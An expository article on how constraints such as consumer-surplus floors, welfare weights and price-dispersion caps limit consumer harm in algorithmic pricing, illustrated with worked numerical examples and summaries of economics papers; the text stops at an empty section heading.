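# Constraints that limit consumer harm in algorithmic pricing and recommendation

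## What does it mean to bound consumer harm with a constraint?

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set prices from data about customers, demand and competing offers. Recommendation systems determine which products a customer sees, and in what order. Firms usually set up both kinds of system to maximize revenue or profit.

Under a constraint on consumer harm, the software still searches for the most profitable prices or rankings, but only among those that keep some measure of harm within a stated limit. The limit might be a maximum gap between the highest and lowest price, or a minimum for what customers as a whole gain from buying.

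### One seller, one product, one price

The definitions here assume one seller, one product, and customers who each want at most one unit. A customer's *willingness to pay*, or valuation, is the highest price at which that customer would buy. If a concert ticket costs 50 dollars, someone who values it at 80 dollars buys it and gains 30 dollars, while someone who values it at 40 dollars doesn't buy it. *Consumer surplus* is willingness to pay minus price, summed over the customers who buy. *Profit*, which economists also call producer surplus, is price minus unit cost, summed over sales, and it equals revenue when the cost is zero.

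Profit and consumer surplus add up to *total surplus*, or social welfare. The price cancels out of that sum because it only moves money from buyer to seller. A higher price lowers total surplus only when it drives away someone who values the product at more than it costs to make.

The demand curve gives, for each price p, the share of customers whose valuation is at least p. *Regulatory Instruments for Fair Personalized Pricing* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) and *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints* (Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei, 2022) both start from this simplified market. Xu and colleagues assume that the seller knows each customer's valuation exactly, while Cohen and colleagues assume that it knows how valuations are distributed in each group of customers. Real sellers know less, because they generally observe only whether a customer bought at the price offered (Kallus and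 Zhou, 2020, *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing*). They therefore rely on a *demand model*, an estimate of how likely customers are to buy at each price. It is hard to determine whether such an estimate can support a promise about consumer welfare.

From here on, the example has customer valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1, a unit cost of zero and a single price p. The population has size 1, so a sum over customers is also an average per customer. At price p, a share 1−p of customers buy, and revenue is p(1−p). Consumer surplus is the area of the triangle between the demand curve and the price line. The triangle's base and height are both 1−p, so its area is (1−p)²/2.

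Raising the price earns more from each customer who still buys but loses sales to those who stop. The two effects balance where 1−2p = 0, at a price of 0.5. At that price, half of the customers buy, revenue is 0.25 and consumer surplus is 0.125.

That adds up to 0.375, which is less than the market could yield. If everyone bought, total surplus would equal the average valuation, 0.5. Tekdir (2026) obtains the same quantity as the area under the demand curve in *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown*. Nobody receives the remaining 0.125, which is the product's value to customers with valuations below 0.5. The seller could serve them at no cost but earns more by excluding them.

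### Different prices for different customers

*Personalized pricing* means charging customers different prices for the same good according to what the seller knows about them, such as charging one visitor a higher room rate because of her browsing history. *Dynamic pricing* means changing a price over time in response to demand, supply or what the seller has learned, such as raising the room rate for everybody on a busy weekend. *Personalised Pricing in the Digital Era* (Capobianco, 2021), a set of slides from the OECD's competition division, makes the same distinction and adds that a personalized price need not equal the customer's willingness to pay.

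When every customer's price equals their valuation, economists call this perfect price discrimination. In the running example, the customer with valuation 0.3 pays 0.3 and the customer with valuation 0.9 pays 0.9. Everyone buys, so total surplus is as high as it can be. The seller gets all of it, so revenue doubles to 0.5 and consumer surplus is 0.

Learning more about customers can lead a seller to set prices that either raise or lower consumer surplus, as the running example shows. Suppose the seller learns only whether a customer's valuation is above or below 0.5. Its best price for the upper half is still 0.5, and all of those customers buy. Its best price for the lower half is 0.25, and half of those customers, who previously bought nothing, now buy. Revenue and consumer surplus both rise. If the seller can instead sort customers into four equal bands, its best prices are 0.125, 0.25,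 0.5 and 0.75, and consumer surplus falls below its original level.

| What the seller knows | Revenue | Consumer surplus | Total surplus | Share who buy | Highest minus lowest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individuals (one price) | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 50% | 0 |
| Upper or lower half | 0.313 | 0.156 | 0.469 | 75% | 0.25 |
| Which quarter | 0.391 | 0.102 | 0.492 | 87.5% | 0.625 |
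| Exact valuation | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 100% | 1 |

*The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2013) proves that, in a given market, any combination of profit and consumer surplus can result from some way of dividing customers into segments, as long as it meets three conditions: consumer surplus is not negative, profit is at least what one uniform price would earn, and total surplus does not exceed the efficient amount. In the running example, if the seller earns exactly 0.25, consumer surplus could be as low as 0 or as high as 0.25, which is twice what the single price gives customers.

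The division that is best for customers groups those with different valuations together. The first segment contains all the customers with the lowest valuation, plus just enough customers with higher valuations that the seller is indifferent between charging the lowest price and its old monopoly price. The seller charges the lowest price in that segment, and the process repeats with the next valuation up. Everyone ends up buying, and the seller earns no more than before. Somebody other than the seller has to control the data, because a seller who can see exact valuations would rather charge each customer their full valuation.

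It is hard to justify either opposing or defending all personalization. The OECD takes a similar view in *Personalised pricing in the digital era*. It says that personalized pricing can help low-end consumers whom sellers would otherwise underserve, but sometimes lowers consumer welfare overall. Constraints attract interest mainly because they can, in principle, permit the helpful kinds of personalization and exclude the rest.

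### Which harm, and which number

The simplest harm to consumers is a higher price. *Algorithms where's the harm* (2021), from the UK Competition and Markets Authority, describes how Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found home and motor insurers using opaque techniques to identify the customers most likely to renew, then raising those customers' prices every year. A constraint can limit the price itself or require consumer surplus to stay above a stated level (a *surplus floor*). A limit on the average price paid can miss this harm, because the average can stay the same while some customers pay more. In the running example, buyers pay 0.5 on average under both the single price and perfect price discrimination, because the many new customers paying low prices offset the higher prices that some existing customers pay.

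Other customers are harmed because they don't buy at all. Consumer surplus measures their loss poorly, since it is zero both for someone who could not afford the product and for someone who paid exactly what it was worth to her. Two measures capture exclusion better. Kallus and Zhou use total access, the share of customers who buy. Cohen and colleagues use the average valuation of the non-buyers, which is 0.25 in the running example at a price of 0.5. A higher average means the excluded customers are missing more value.

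A customer may also object that the seller treats her worse than somebody else, so some constraints limit differences between individuals or groups. A *price-dispersion cap* limits the difference or ratio between the highest and lowest prices individuals are charged for the same good. A *group fairness constraint* limits the gap between groups, such as men and women, in average price, in the share who buy or in surplus per person. *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing* (2025) studies a stricter version, in which every protected group must face the same distribution of prices. Group gaps can arise even if the seller never looks at group membership. Kallus and Zhou note that the Princeton Review, a test-preparation company, set prices by zip code and that Asian customers faced higher prices as a result. Limits on differences can also miss harm that affects everyone, since a seller who charges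 everybody 0.9 has no price gap even though hardly anyone buys.

The fourth harm is price steering, which doesn't change any price. Capobianco defines it as manipulating search results to show more expensive products to consumers with a higher willingness to pay. Two people may see the same hotel at the same rate, but one of them finds it on the third page. A constraint on steering therefore has to limit some property of the list, such as how much less a customer gains from the top products than from the best ones available.

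The best policy in the table depends on the measure. Perfect price discrimination has the largest share of customers who buy, the single price has the smallest price gap, and the two-way split has the highest consumer surplus. Anyone who writes a constraint therefore has to decide first which of these customers to protect.

### Maximizing within a bound

With a measure chosen, every constraint in this field has the same general form:

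*maximize revenue, subject to harm ≤ bound.*

The seller chooses a policy, which may be a single price, a price for each group, a rule that sets prices from customer data, or an ordering of products. The constraint puts a ceiling on a measure of harm or a floor under a measure of benefit, such as consumer surplus. Xu and colleagues, for example, maximize profit while limiting the difference between the highest and lowest prices to a fixed amount. Cohen and colleagues maximize profit from two groups subject to a *fairness level* α, the share of the unconstrained gap between the groups that must be removed. The constraint has no effect at α = 0 and requires the gap to close entirely at α = 1.

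Suppose the seller in the running example can choose only among the four policies in the table. Without a constraint, it would pick the last, perfect price discrimination. A floor of 0.12 on consumer surplus rules out the last two policies. The two-way split is then the most profitable choice, and it leaves customers with 0.156, more than the floor requires. A rule that at least 80 percent of customers must buy would not change the seller's choice, because perfect price discrimination easily satisfies it, and the seller would still take all the surplus. A constraint binds if it changes the seller's choice and is slack if it does not.

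The main alternative to a constraint is to put harm into the objective. A *penalty* subtracts from revenue some coefficient times the harm. A *welfare-weighted objective* adds consumer surplus, times a weight, to profit. Both set the rate at which the firm trades earnings against consumer outcomes, but not the level of harm or surplus that results. In the running example, with one price and a weight of 0.5 on consumer surplus, the best price is one third and consumer surplus is 0.22. The same weight would produce a different surplus in a market with different demand, so the surplus can't be predicted from the weight alone.

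How much the choice between a constraint and a penalty matters depends partly on whether the problem is convex. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper on training neural networks, show that for convex problems the right penalty coefficient makes the solution of the constrained problem a solution of the penalized one too. That coefficient is the Lagrange multiplier, which in pricing is the revenue given up for one more unit of whatever the constraint protects. For non-convex problems there may be no such coefficient, and even where one exists it can be hard to find. In one of their experiments, a classifier had to give a certain class an average predicted probability of at least 70 percent. They tried 20 coefficients across six orders of magnitude, and none landed on that target. Among those that exceeded it, the closest reached 74 percent accuracy, against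 84 percent for a method that adjusted the coefficient during training. They concede that a finer search might well have found a suitable value, and they tested a classifier rather than a pricing system, so the experiment is better evidence that a coefficient can be hard to find than of how hard it would be to find one for pricing.

Their other argument carries over to pricing more directly. A stated level is a claim that others can check, report and contest. Loosening it is visible, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient can pass for routine tuning. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, had made the related point from practice that a constraint "has absolute meaning", so adding more constraints does not change what it requires, while penalty weights can interact in unexpected ways.

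Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit soft preferences and quantities without a clear threshold. Some consumer harms are probably like that. If a firm would accept slightly lower consumer surplus for a large gain in revenue, a weight describes that trade-off more accurately than a floor would. A legal prohibition does not allow such a trade-off.

### Who sets the limit

A seller can set a constraint for itself, or the law can impose one. Cohen and colleagues treat the two alike because the optimization is identical once the measure and the level are fixed, but in practice they differ a good deal. A firm that limits itself, perhaps to keep its customers' trust, picks both the measure and the level, checks compliance against its own demand model, and can change the constraint without telling anyone. A regulator has to choose a measure that an outsider can verify. This favours prices,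 which investigators can collect, over surplus, which depends on customers' valuations. Cohen and colleagues' legal examples fit this pattern. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects borrowers against discrimination on grounds such as race and sex, and in 2020 New York State banned price differences based on gender.

A drawback of price rules is that the seller will adjust its other prices in response. *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (2026) analyzes this for a limit on price changes between two periods, and finds that the seller complies with the same limit in different ways depending on the market. In some markets it charges the high price from the start, even though demand is still low, and consumer surplus falls. In others it charges a price in between, and consumer surplus rises.

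Regulators usually lack the information to bound consumer surplus directly. Tekdir observes that they rarely know the demand curve and usually know at most the range of values that consumers place on a good. He then works out what a regulator can infer about consumer surplus from that range and the seller's profit. If valuations can lie anywhere up to 1 and the seller earns 0.25, as in the running example, consumer surplus could be anything from 0 to about 0.35, depending on the market and on how finely the seller divides it.

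## What does a floor on consumer surplus cost the seller?

In the running example, the problem of maximizing revenue under a surplus floor of s is

*maximize p(1−p), subject to (1−p)²/2 ≥ s.*

The seller's preferred price of 0.5 already gives customers a surplus of 0.125, so a floor at or below that level changes nothing. Suppose the floor is 0.18. Below 0.5, a higher price raises revenue but lowers surplus, so the seller picks the highest price that still meets the floor. Consumer surplus at price p is (1−p)²/2, which equals 0.18 at a price of 0.4. Revenue falls 4 percent, from 0.25 to 0.24, while consumer surplus rises 44 percent.

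The loss is small because revenue from new customers offsets most of the discount. Cutting the price by 0.1 saves existing buyers, who are half the population, a total of 0.05. Another tenth of the population now buys, paying 0.04 in total and gaining 0.005 in consumer surplus. The seller therefore recovers four fifths of the revenue it gave up on existing buyers.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to form the *Lagrangian*, which adds the constraint to the objective at a rate λ:

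*L = p(1−p) + λ[(1−p)²/2 − s].*

At the best price, the derivative of L with respect to p is zero, so 1−2p = λ(1−p). At a price of 0.4, this gives λ = 1/3, so raising the floor from 0.18 to 0.181 would cost the seller about 0.00033 in revenue. This marginal cost is higher than the average cost of the surplus the floor has already added, which is less than a fifth of a unit of revenue per unit of surplus. A learning system that has no formula for demand can search for λ by dual ascent, raising it when surplus is below the floor and lowering it when surplus is above the floor.

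| Floor on surplus | Price | Revenue | Revenue lost | Surplus gained | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 or less | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.151 | 0.45 | 0.248 | 1% | 21% | 0.18 |
| 0.180 | 0.40 | 0.240 | 4% | 44% | 0.33 |
| 0.245 | 0.30 | 0.210 | 16% | 96% | 0.57 |
| 0.320 | 0.20 | 0.160 | 36% | 156% | 0.75 |
| 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 300% | 1 |

### Why the first units of protection are cheap

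Revenue is flat at its maximum, so a small price cut costs the seller very little. In the running example, a price that is d below 0.5 costs the seller d² and gives customers d/2 + d²/2. A cut of 0.01 costs the seller 0.0001 and gives customers about 0.005, roughly fifty times as much. For a cut of 0.1, customers gain only five and a half times what the seller loses. Near the seller's best price on any smooth demand curve, the loss grows with the square of the price cut, while the gain grows in proportion to the cut because every existing buyer saves the full amount.

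The result also holds when the seller sets many prices at once. Jia and Tong (2016), in *Dynamic Pricing and Distributed Energy Management for Demand Response*, model an electricity retailer that announces 24 hourly prices a day ahead to customers who run air conditioning. They plot the *Pareto frontier*, the highest profit the retailer can earn at each level of consumer surplus. Its slope is zero at the profit maximum and steepens steadily to −1, where prices equal cost and profit is zero.

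The flat region only helps a seller that starts at its profit-maximizing price. If competition or an earlier rule has already pushed the price down, even the first additional unit of consumer surplus costs the seller substantial profit. Jia and Tong simulated their retailer with weather and wholesale prices from Hartford, Connecticut, in July 2012. Reducing profit from 85 units to zero raised consumer surplus by about 92 units, which is close to one for one, so most of this range lies far from the flat part of the curve. In the simulation, the cost also depended on which prices the seller could adjust. At a profit of 85, a single price for the whole day left customers 31 units worse off than the best hourly prices did, while at zero profit the difference was less than one unit.

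A floor can also put a seller with fixed costs out of business. Suppose the seller in the running example also pays 0.24 for rent and staff. Its profit at a price of 0.5 is then 0.01, and a floor of 0.18 removes all of it. A slightly higher floor would close the business and leave customers with no surplus.

When the margin on each unit is thin, a small mistake in setting the price or the floor can be very costly. With a unit cost of 0.9, the most profitable price is 0.95, and cutting it by 1 percent lowers profit by 3.6 percent, compared with 0.01 percent when the unit cost is zero. The percentage trade-off between profit and surplus is the same in both markets, so 44 percent more surplus lowers profit by 4 percent in each. But with a unit cost of 0.9, moving the price from 0.95 to 0.94 is enough to produce that change.

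The argument fails outright when large groups of customers start buying at the same price. Suppose that 60 percent of customers value the product at 1 and 40 percent value it at 0.5. The seller's best single price is 1, which earns 0.6 and leaves no surplus. Cutting the price to 0.9 attracts no new customers, so even the first unit of surplus costs the seller a full unit of revenue. Just above a price of 0.5, revenue has fallen to about 0.3. At 0.5 the second group starts buying, and revenue jumps to 0.5. A seller facing any surplus floor between 0.1 and 0.3 would therefore charge 0.5, which produces a surplus of 0.3.

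### Using a weight instead of a floor

With a welfare-weighted objective, the seller instead maximizes profit plus λ times consumer surplus. Let D be the number of customers who buy at price p, and c the unit cost. A small price increase earns the seller D per unit of increase from those who keep buying and loses the margin p−c on each customer who leaves. It also takes D from consumers, which the objective counts at a rate of λ. These effects balance when

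*(p−c)/p = (1−λ)/ε,*

where ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage of sales lost for each 1 percent increase in price. If λ is 0, this is the ordinary monopoly markup. If λ is 1, the price equals cost. With a unit cost of 10 dollars and a constant elasticity of 2, the price is 20 dollars at λ = 0, 15 dollars at λ = 1/3 and 10 dollars at λ = 1.

In the running example, a weight of 1/3 leads to a price of 0.4, the same price as the floor of 0.18. Jia and Tong prove that, for their retailer, varying the floor and varying the weight trace out the same frontier. Under any demand, the price that maximizes the weighted objective is also the most profitable price that gives customers at least as much surplus, because a more profitable one would score higher on the weighted objective. The converse, that every floor has a matching weight, depends on the frontier being concave, as it is with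 their linear demand.

Regulators usually write the objective the other way round, with a weight of 1 on consumer surplus and a smaller weight α on profit. *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy*, a 2025 paper on a regulator that cannot pay the firm, uses this form. At α = 0 its regulator cares only about consumers, and at α = 1 it maximizes total surplus. A weight of α on profit is the same as λ = 1/α, so λ is above 1 whenever α is below 1. The markup rule then produces a price below cost, so the regulator must also require that the firm doesn't lose money.

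*Ramsey–Boiteux pricing* is the classic solution to a similar problem, in which a regulator maximizes total surplus subject to a floor on profit, whereas the seller here maximizes profit subject to a floor on consumer surplus. Frank Ramsey derived the principle for taxes in 1927, and Marcel Boiteux applied it in 1956 to public monopolies whose fixed costs are so high that pricing at marginal cost would bankrupt them. If μ is the multiplier on the profit floor, the markup is μ/(1+μ) divided by the elasticity, which is the rule above with λ = 1/(1+μ). In the running example, a regulator that requires revenue of at least 0.24 chooses the same price as the seller, 0.4, with μ = 2.

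When a firm sells several products, the rule still puts the highest markup on the customers with the fewest alternatives, even with a floor on consumer surplus. Suppose one product has an elasticity of 2 and another has an elasticity of 4. Without the floor, the markups would be 50 percent and 25 percent of the price. At λ = 1/3, they are 33 percent and 17 percent, so the floor lowers both by a third and leaves their order unchanged. The floor applies to the combined surplus of all customers and doesn't limit the markup that any one group pays.

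### When some customers count for more than others

One response is to give customers different weights. This requires an ethical judgement about whose gains matter most and an empirical judgement about what willingness to pay reveals about a customer. *Optimal In-Kind Redistribution* (2024) contrasts housing and education with childcare and disability care. In housing and education, people with a high willingness to pay tend to be richer, so a planner who cares about inequality gives them a lower weight. In childcare and disability care, a high willingness to pay tends to indicate need, so the planner gives these people a higher weight. A firm that sets its own weights has no particular reason to follow either pattern and might well favour the customers it most wants to keep.

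With a single price, the average weight of the customers who buy replaces λ in the markup rule. Suppose that the weights in the running example fall evenly from 2/3 for the lowest valuation to 0 for the highest, so that they still average 1/3. The price then rises from 0.40 to 0.45, even though the objective now favours people with low valuations. The customers with the highest weights don't buy at either price, and most of the benefit of a price cut goes to customers with low weights. If the weights instead rise with valuation, again averaging 1/3, the price falls to 0.35.

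A seller can serve low-valuation consumers better by offering more than one version of a product. Mäkimattila (2026), in *Inequality-Aware Regulation*, studies a monopolist that sells a menu of qualities and knows its own costs better than the regulator does. When the regulator puts more weight on consumers with lower willingness to pay, the best regulation requires affordable basic options and leaves the firm free to design and price everything above them. If the regulator's concern for these consumers is strong, a single basic option is enough. New York's Affordable Broadband Act similarly requires internet providers to sell an affordable basic-speed service and leaves them flexibility in pricing faster ones.

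Profits from premium buyers fund the low basic price. Those buyers still gain from the regulation, because the firm has to limit their price to keep them from switching to the basic option. The regulator keeps the basic option's quality below the level that would maximize total surplus, because a better basic product would attract premium buyers, force premium prices down and leave less profit to fund the low basic price. A better basic product would also require the regulator either to leave low-cost firms with more profit or to accept a greater risk that high-cost firms shut down. If the regulator instead gives more weight to buyers who are willing to pay more, Mäkimattila finds that it can be best to require one subsidized premium option and leave the cheaper ones unregulated.

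The extra instrument also changes the effect of making weights more unequal. *Topping Up and Optimal Redistribution* (2026) considers a planner who can offer a free public option. In that model, raising everybody's weight or spreading the weights further apart around the same average never reduces the amount of redistribution. With the single price above, spreading them apart made the product more expensive.

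Weights can also come from a general attitude to inequality. *Incorporating Social Welfare in Program-Evaluation and Treatment Choice* (2021) uses a standard formula in which a person with resources W contributes W^(1−ε)/(1−ε) to social welfare. W is the person's income adjusted for the value of being able to buy the product at its current price, and ε is aversion to inequality, not elasticity. An extra dollar for that person has a weight of W^(−ε). With ε = 0, all dollars count equally. With ε = 0.5, a dollar for someone whose W is 10,000 dollars counts twice as much as a dollar for someone whose W is 40,000.

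Mäkimattila notes that these weights change as prices change people's resources, so fixed weights are only a local approximation. The approximation is probably harmless for concert tickets, but rent or medicine can take up enough of people's income for the error to matter.

### Floors that no weight can reproduce

A weight on consumer surplus cannot always replace a floor, as the market with two groups of customers shows. A price of 1 scores 0.6 on the weighted objective, while a price of 0.5 scores 0.5 + 0.3λ. The seller charges 1 for weights below 1/3 and 0.5 for weights between 1/3 and 1. No weight makes it charge 0.9, the best single price under a floor of 0.06. Someone tuning the weight to reach a surplus of 0.06 would see surplus jump from 0 to 0.3.

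The seller can meet the floor at a lower cost by randomizing its price. If it charges 1 half of the time and 0.5 the other half, average revenue is 0.55 and average surplus is 0.15. The best single price that meets a floor of 0.15 earns only 0.5. Randomizing halves the cost of the floor, but it has drawbacks. The floor holds only on average, customers who value the product at 0.5 can buy it only half of the time, and identical customers pay very different prices. A shop that alternated its prices by day would also give people a reason to wait, which a model with a single purchase leaves out.

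In *Pareto-Efficient Multi-Buyer Mechanisms*, Babaioff, Chen and colleagues (2026) work out when a seller maximizing revenue subject to a surplus floor needs to randomize its price. They form the Lagrangian and follow the solution as the multiplier λ rises. Their case of one buyer with an unknown valuation is mathematically the same as a population of customers facing a common price. They prove that the seller never needs to randomize over more than two prices, neither above the monopoly price. If revenue is a concave function of the share of customers who buy, a condition called *regularity*, one price is enough. The running example is regular, which is why the surplus floor and the weight on surplus gave the same result there.

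Without regularity, a single price can earn an arbitrarily small fraction of what the best lottery earns, but the construction that shows this is extreme. In one version, one customer in 2,000 values the product at a million, and most of the others value it at very little. The best lottery charges a million about 0.6 percent of the time and 1 otherwise, and it earns roughly seven times as much as any single price that meets the same floor. Babaioff and colleagues show that under a weaker condition than regularity, which allows revenue to dip but not too sharply, a single price can always earn at least 82 percent of the best lottery's revenue. Requiring a single price is therefore unlikely to reduce revenue drastically for ordinary products.

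When several buyers compete for one item, the seller runs an auction. In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, or a minimum called the reserve if that is higher. With two buyers whose valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the revenue-maximizing reserve is 0.5, which on average gives the seller 0.417 and the buyers a combined surplus of 0.167. Removing the reserve doubles the buyers' surplus to 0.333 and lowers revenue by only a fifth, to 0.333.

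A floor above 0.333 costs the seller much more revenue. The reserve is already zero, so the seller can help buyers further only by weakening the competition between them. At the extreme, it gives the item to one of them at random for free. Buyers then get 0.5, the seller gets nothing, and total surplus falls from 0.667 to 0.5 because the item often goes to the person who values it less. To meet a floor in between, the seller can randomize between the auction and the giveaway, and every extra unit of buyer surplus costs two units of revenue. Weights are of little use here because the seller runs the plain auction at any weight between 1 and 2, gives the item away at any weight above 2, and is indifferent among all the mixtures at exactly 2.

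Babaioff and colleagues prove that this two-stage pattern holds whenever the *hazard rate* rises with valuation, which means that very high valuations are relatively rare. The hazard rate is the density of buyers at a given valuation divided by the share of buyers at or above it. For regular distributions in which the hazard rate falls, very high valuations are more common, and lowering the reserve is enough along the whole frontier. The plain auction is then also the best mechanism for the buyers.

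Some gaps in the set of possible outcomes don't matter for a floor on consumer surplus. Kyriazis (2026), in *Designing Markets for Screening*, considers someone who chooses the mix of customers in a market, after which the seller designs its own menu of qualities and prices. When some customers cost more to serve than others, the set of possible pairs of profit and consumer surplus can have gaps. Dividing the market into segments fills them, but they lie on the side of the set where consumer surplus is low, so segmentation doesn't raise the highest consumer surplus available at any level of profit.

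The effect of a weight on consumer surplus also depends on what the person applying it controls. In Kyriazis's model, if consumer surplus gets no more weight than profit, the best market contains only the highest-value customers and the seller takes all the surplus. *Screening and Segmenting* (2024) also finds that every objective favouring profit over consumer surplus leads to the same division of the market. A weight of 1/3 on consumers has an effect when it is used to set the price, but none when the seller can still set prices afterwards.

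### How high to set the floor

None of this determines where the floor should be. Babaioff and colleagues analyze one proposal, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution from bargaining theory, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. In the running example, the seller can earn at most 0.25 and customers can get at most 0.5. A price of 0.2 gives both sides 64 percent of their maximum, which amounts to a floor of 0.32. Babaioff and colleagues prove that this rule always preserves at least half of the maximum total surplus, whatever the distribution of valuations. The better-known Nash solution, which maximizes the product of everyone's gains, can preserve almost none of that surplus when there are many buyers.

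Both rules require the seller to know demand. In *The Optimality of Constant Mark-Up Pricing*, Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2023) study a seller that knows only its costs. It sells a product in varying quality. A customer with valuation v gets a benefit of vq from quality q, which costs the seller q^η/η, where η is the elasticity of cost. The seller wants to guarantee itself the largest possible share of the efficient surplus as profit. The efficient surplus is the total that would result if every customer received the ideal quality for them. The seller achieves this guarantee by charging a constant markup on each increment of quality, equal to (η−1)/η of the price.

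With η = 2, the markup is half the price. The seller then earns exactly a quarter of the efficient surplus and consumers receive exactly half, whatever the demand. A seller using this rule can therefore promise customers half of the efficient surplus without estimating anyone's willingness to pay, which most other surplus floors require.

When η = 2, consumers can receive at most half of the efficient surplus from a profit-maximizing seller that knows demand. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris calculate that if the seller earns a share β, consumers get at most 2(√β − β). This limit is highest, at 0.5, when β is 0.25, and it falls to 0.32 when β is 0.64 and to zero when β is 1. A floor above half of that surplus would therefore bind in every market with this cost function. These figures compare different markets, each with its own profit-maximizing menu, so they don't show what one seller would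 lose by lowering its prices.

When valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single seller that knows demand and has no floor earns 50 percent of the efficient surplus and leaves consumers 25 percent. With a floor of 50 percent for consumers, it would still earn about 41 percent. The constant markup meets the same floor but earns only 25 percent. In this market, the seller therefore loses more from not knowing demand (about 16 percentage points) than from the floor (about 9).

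Many firms already price this way. *Procurement without Priors* (2025), which restates the result, cites interviews from 1939 in which businesspeople described adding a fixed margin to their costs. One explanation is that this spares them from estimating demand. But the guarantee depends on the seller being able to vary the quality or quantity each customer buys. As η grows, the model approaches the sale of a single indivisible item, such as the concert ticket, and the share of surplus the seller can guarantee itself shrinks to zero.

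## What happens when the spread of personalized prices is capped?

A price-dispersion cap is easier for a regulator to check than a surplus floor. Xu and colleagues analyze two versions, both for a seller that knows the most each customer would pay and would otherwise charge that amount. Under a *difference cap*, the highest price may exceed the lowest by at most ε. Under a *ratio cap*, the highest margin (price minus unit cost) may be at most γ times the lowest. If a product costs 9 dollars to make and sells for between 10 and 12 dollars, the price difference is 2 dollars. The margins run from 1 to 3 dollars, so the ratio is 3. An outsider therefore needs the seller's costs as well as its prices to check a ratio cap.

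### How the seller responds

Under either cap, the seller picks a lower price and an upper price. Customers who value the product below the lower price don't buy, those whose valuations fall between the two prices pay their full valuation, and those with higher valuations pay the upper price. Only this last group gains anything, so consumer surplus depends only on the upper price. Total surplus depends only on the lower price, which determines who buys.

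In the running example, suppose that a seller under a difference cap raises both prices slightly. It earns the increase from each of the 1−p_u customers who pay the upper price p_u. It also loses a sale worth p_l for each customer that the higher lower price p_l drives away. Customers in between still pay their valuation. The two effects balance when 1−p_u = p_l, and since the prices are ε apart,

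*p_l = (1−ε)/2 and p_u = (1+ε)/2.*

| Cap ε | Lowest price | Highest price | Share who buy | Consumer surplus | Profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no limit) | 0 | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.031 | 0.438 | 0.469 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 60% | 0.080 | 0.340 | 0.420 |
| 0 (one price) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.375 |

Capping the spread at 0.2 reduces the seller's profit by 0.16 and raises consumer surplus by 0.08. The remaining 0.08 is lost because 40 percent of customers no longer buy. Consumer surplus doesn't measure this loss of access.

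In this market, a difference cap costs the seller two units of profit for every unit of consumer surplus it creates. A surplus floor would be cheaper for a seller with this much information. The seller could meet a floor of 0.08 by giving 0.08 in discounts and keep selling to everyone.

The ratio cap is even more wasteful. With γ at about 1.22, the upper price is again 0.6 and consumer surplus is again 0.08, but the lower price is 0.49 instead of 0.40. Only 51 percent of customers buy, and profit is 0.30 instead of 0.34. Raising the lower price by one cent now lets the seller raise the upper price by 1.22 cents, so excluding people at the bottom is more profitable. Xu and colleagues prove that the difference cap gives at least as much profit and total surplus as the ratio cap at any given level of consumer surplus, as long as demand meets a slightly stronger regularity condition. They still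 consider the ratio cap more suitable for policy, because the same γ can apply to products at very different price levels. An ε chosen for concert tickets, for example, would be meaningless for cars.

### When a tighter cap helps customers

Tightening either cap lowers profit and total surplus under that same regularity condition. Tightening the ratio cap always raises consumer surplus. Xu and colleagues can prove the same for the difference cap over the whole range of ε only if the hazard rate never falls as valuations rise. Uniform, exponential and logistic demand all satisfy this condition.

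Some power-law distributions, in which a few customers have very high valuations, are regular but have a falling hazard rate. For these, the proof covers only caps above the point at which ε is twice the lower price that the seller would choose. Below that point, tightening the cap can reduce consumer surplus. In one simulated market, a share 1/(1+v)² of customers have a valuation of at least v. If the seller must charge everyone the same price, it charges 1, a quarter of customers buy, profit is 0.25 and consumer surplus is 0.50. If it may vary its prices by up to 0.34, it charges between 0.50 and 0.84, 44 percent of customers buy, profit is 0.34 and consumer surplus is 0.54. Tightening the cap from 0.34 to zero would therefore reduce both profit and consumer surplus. Low valuations are so common in this market that a seller with some room to vary its prices lowers the whole range to reach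 customers who have them.

The theorem's threshold is about 0.61 here, but customers keep gaining from a tighter cap down to 0.34, so the guarantee is conservative. A ratio cap never harms customers in this market, but it also never gives them more than the 0.50 they get from a single price.

Xu and colleagues also apply the caps to demand curves they estimate from real data. Some of the data come from an earlier study that measured willingness to pay for a can of Coca-Cola on a public beach and for a piece of pound cake on a ferry in Kiel, Germany. Another dataset comes from a Swedish survey that asked people whether they would take a vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis at a random price between 100 and 1,000 kronor. The largest dataset consists of 208,085 applications to an American online car lender. The hazard rates for the vaccine and the loans fluctuate but rise overall. In all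 four markets, tighter caps raised consumer surplus and lowered profit and total surplus, as the theory predicts.

The paper reports these results as curves, but its fitted demand for Coca-Cola is simple enough to calculate some values. In local currency, half of the beachgoers would pay about 1.15 for a can. A seller that charged everyone their valuation would earn 1.15 per customer and leave customers no gain. With a cap of 0.50 on the difference between prices, it would earn about 0.90 and customers would gain 0.16. With a single price, it would earn 0.63 and customers would gain 0.34. These are predictions from estimated demand, and no customer in any of the datasets bought under a cap, so the exercise mostly confirms that real demand curves can have the shape that the theorems require. The discussion of the real data places the ratio cap's curve above the difference cap's, which is probably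 a mistake because it contradicts the theorem, the simulations and the paper's conclusion.

### Caps on a seller that knows less

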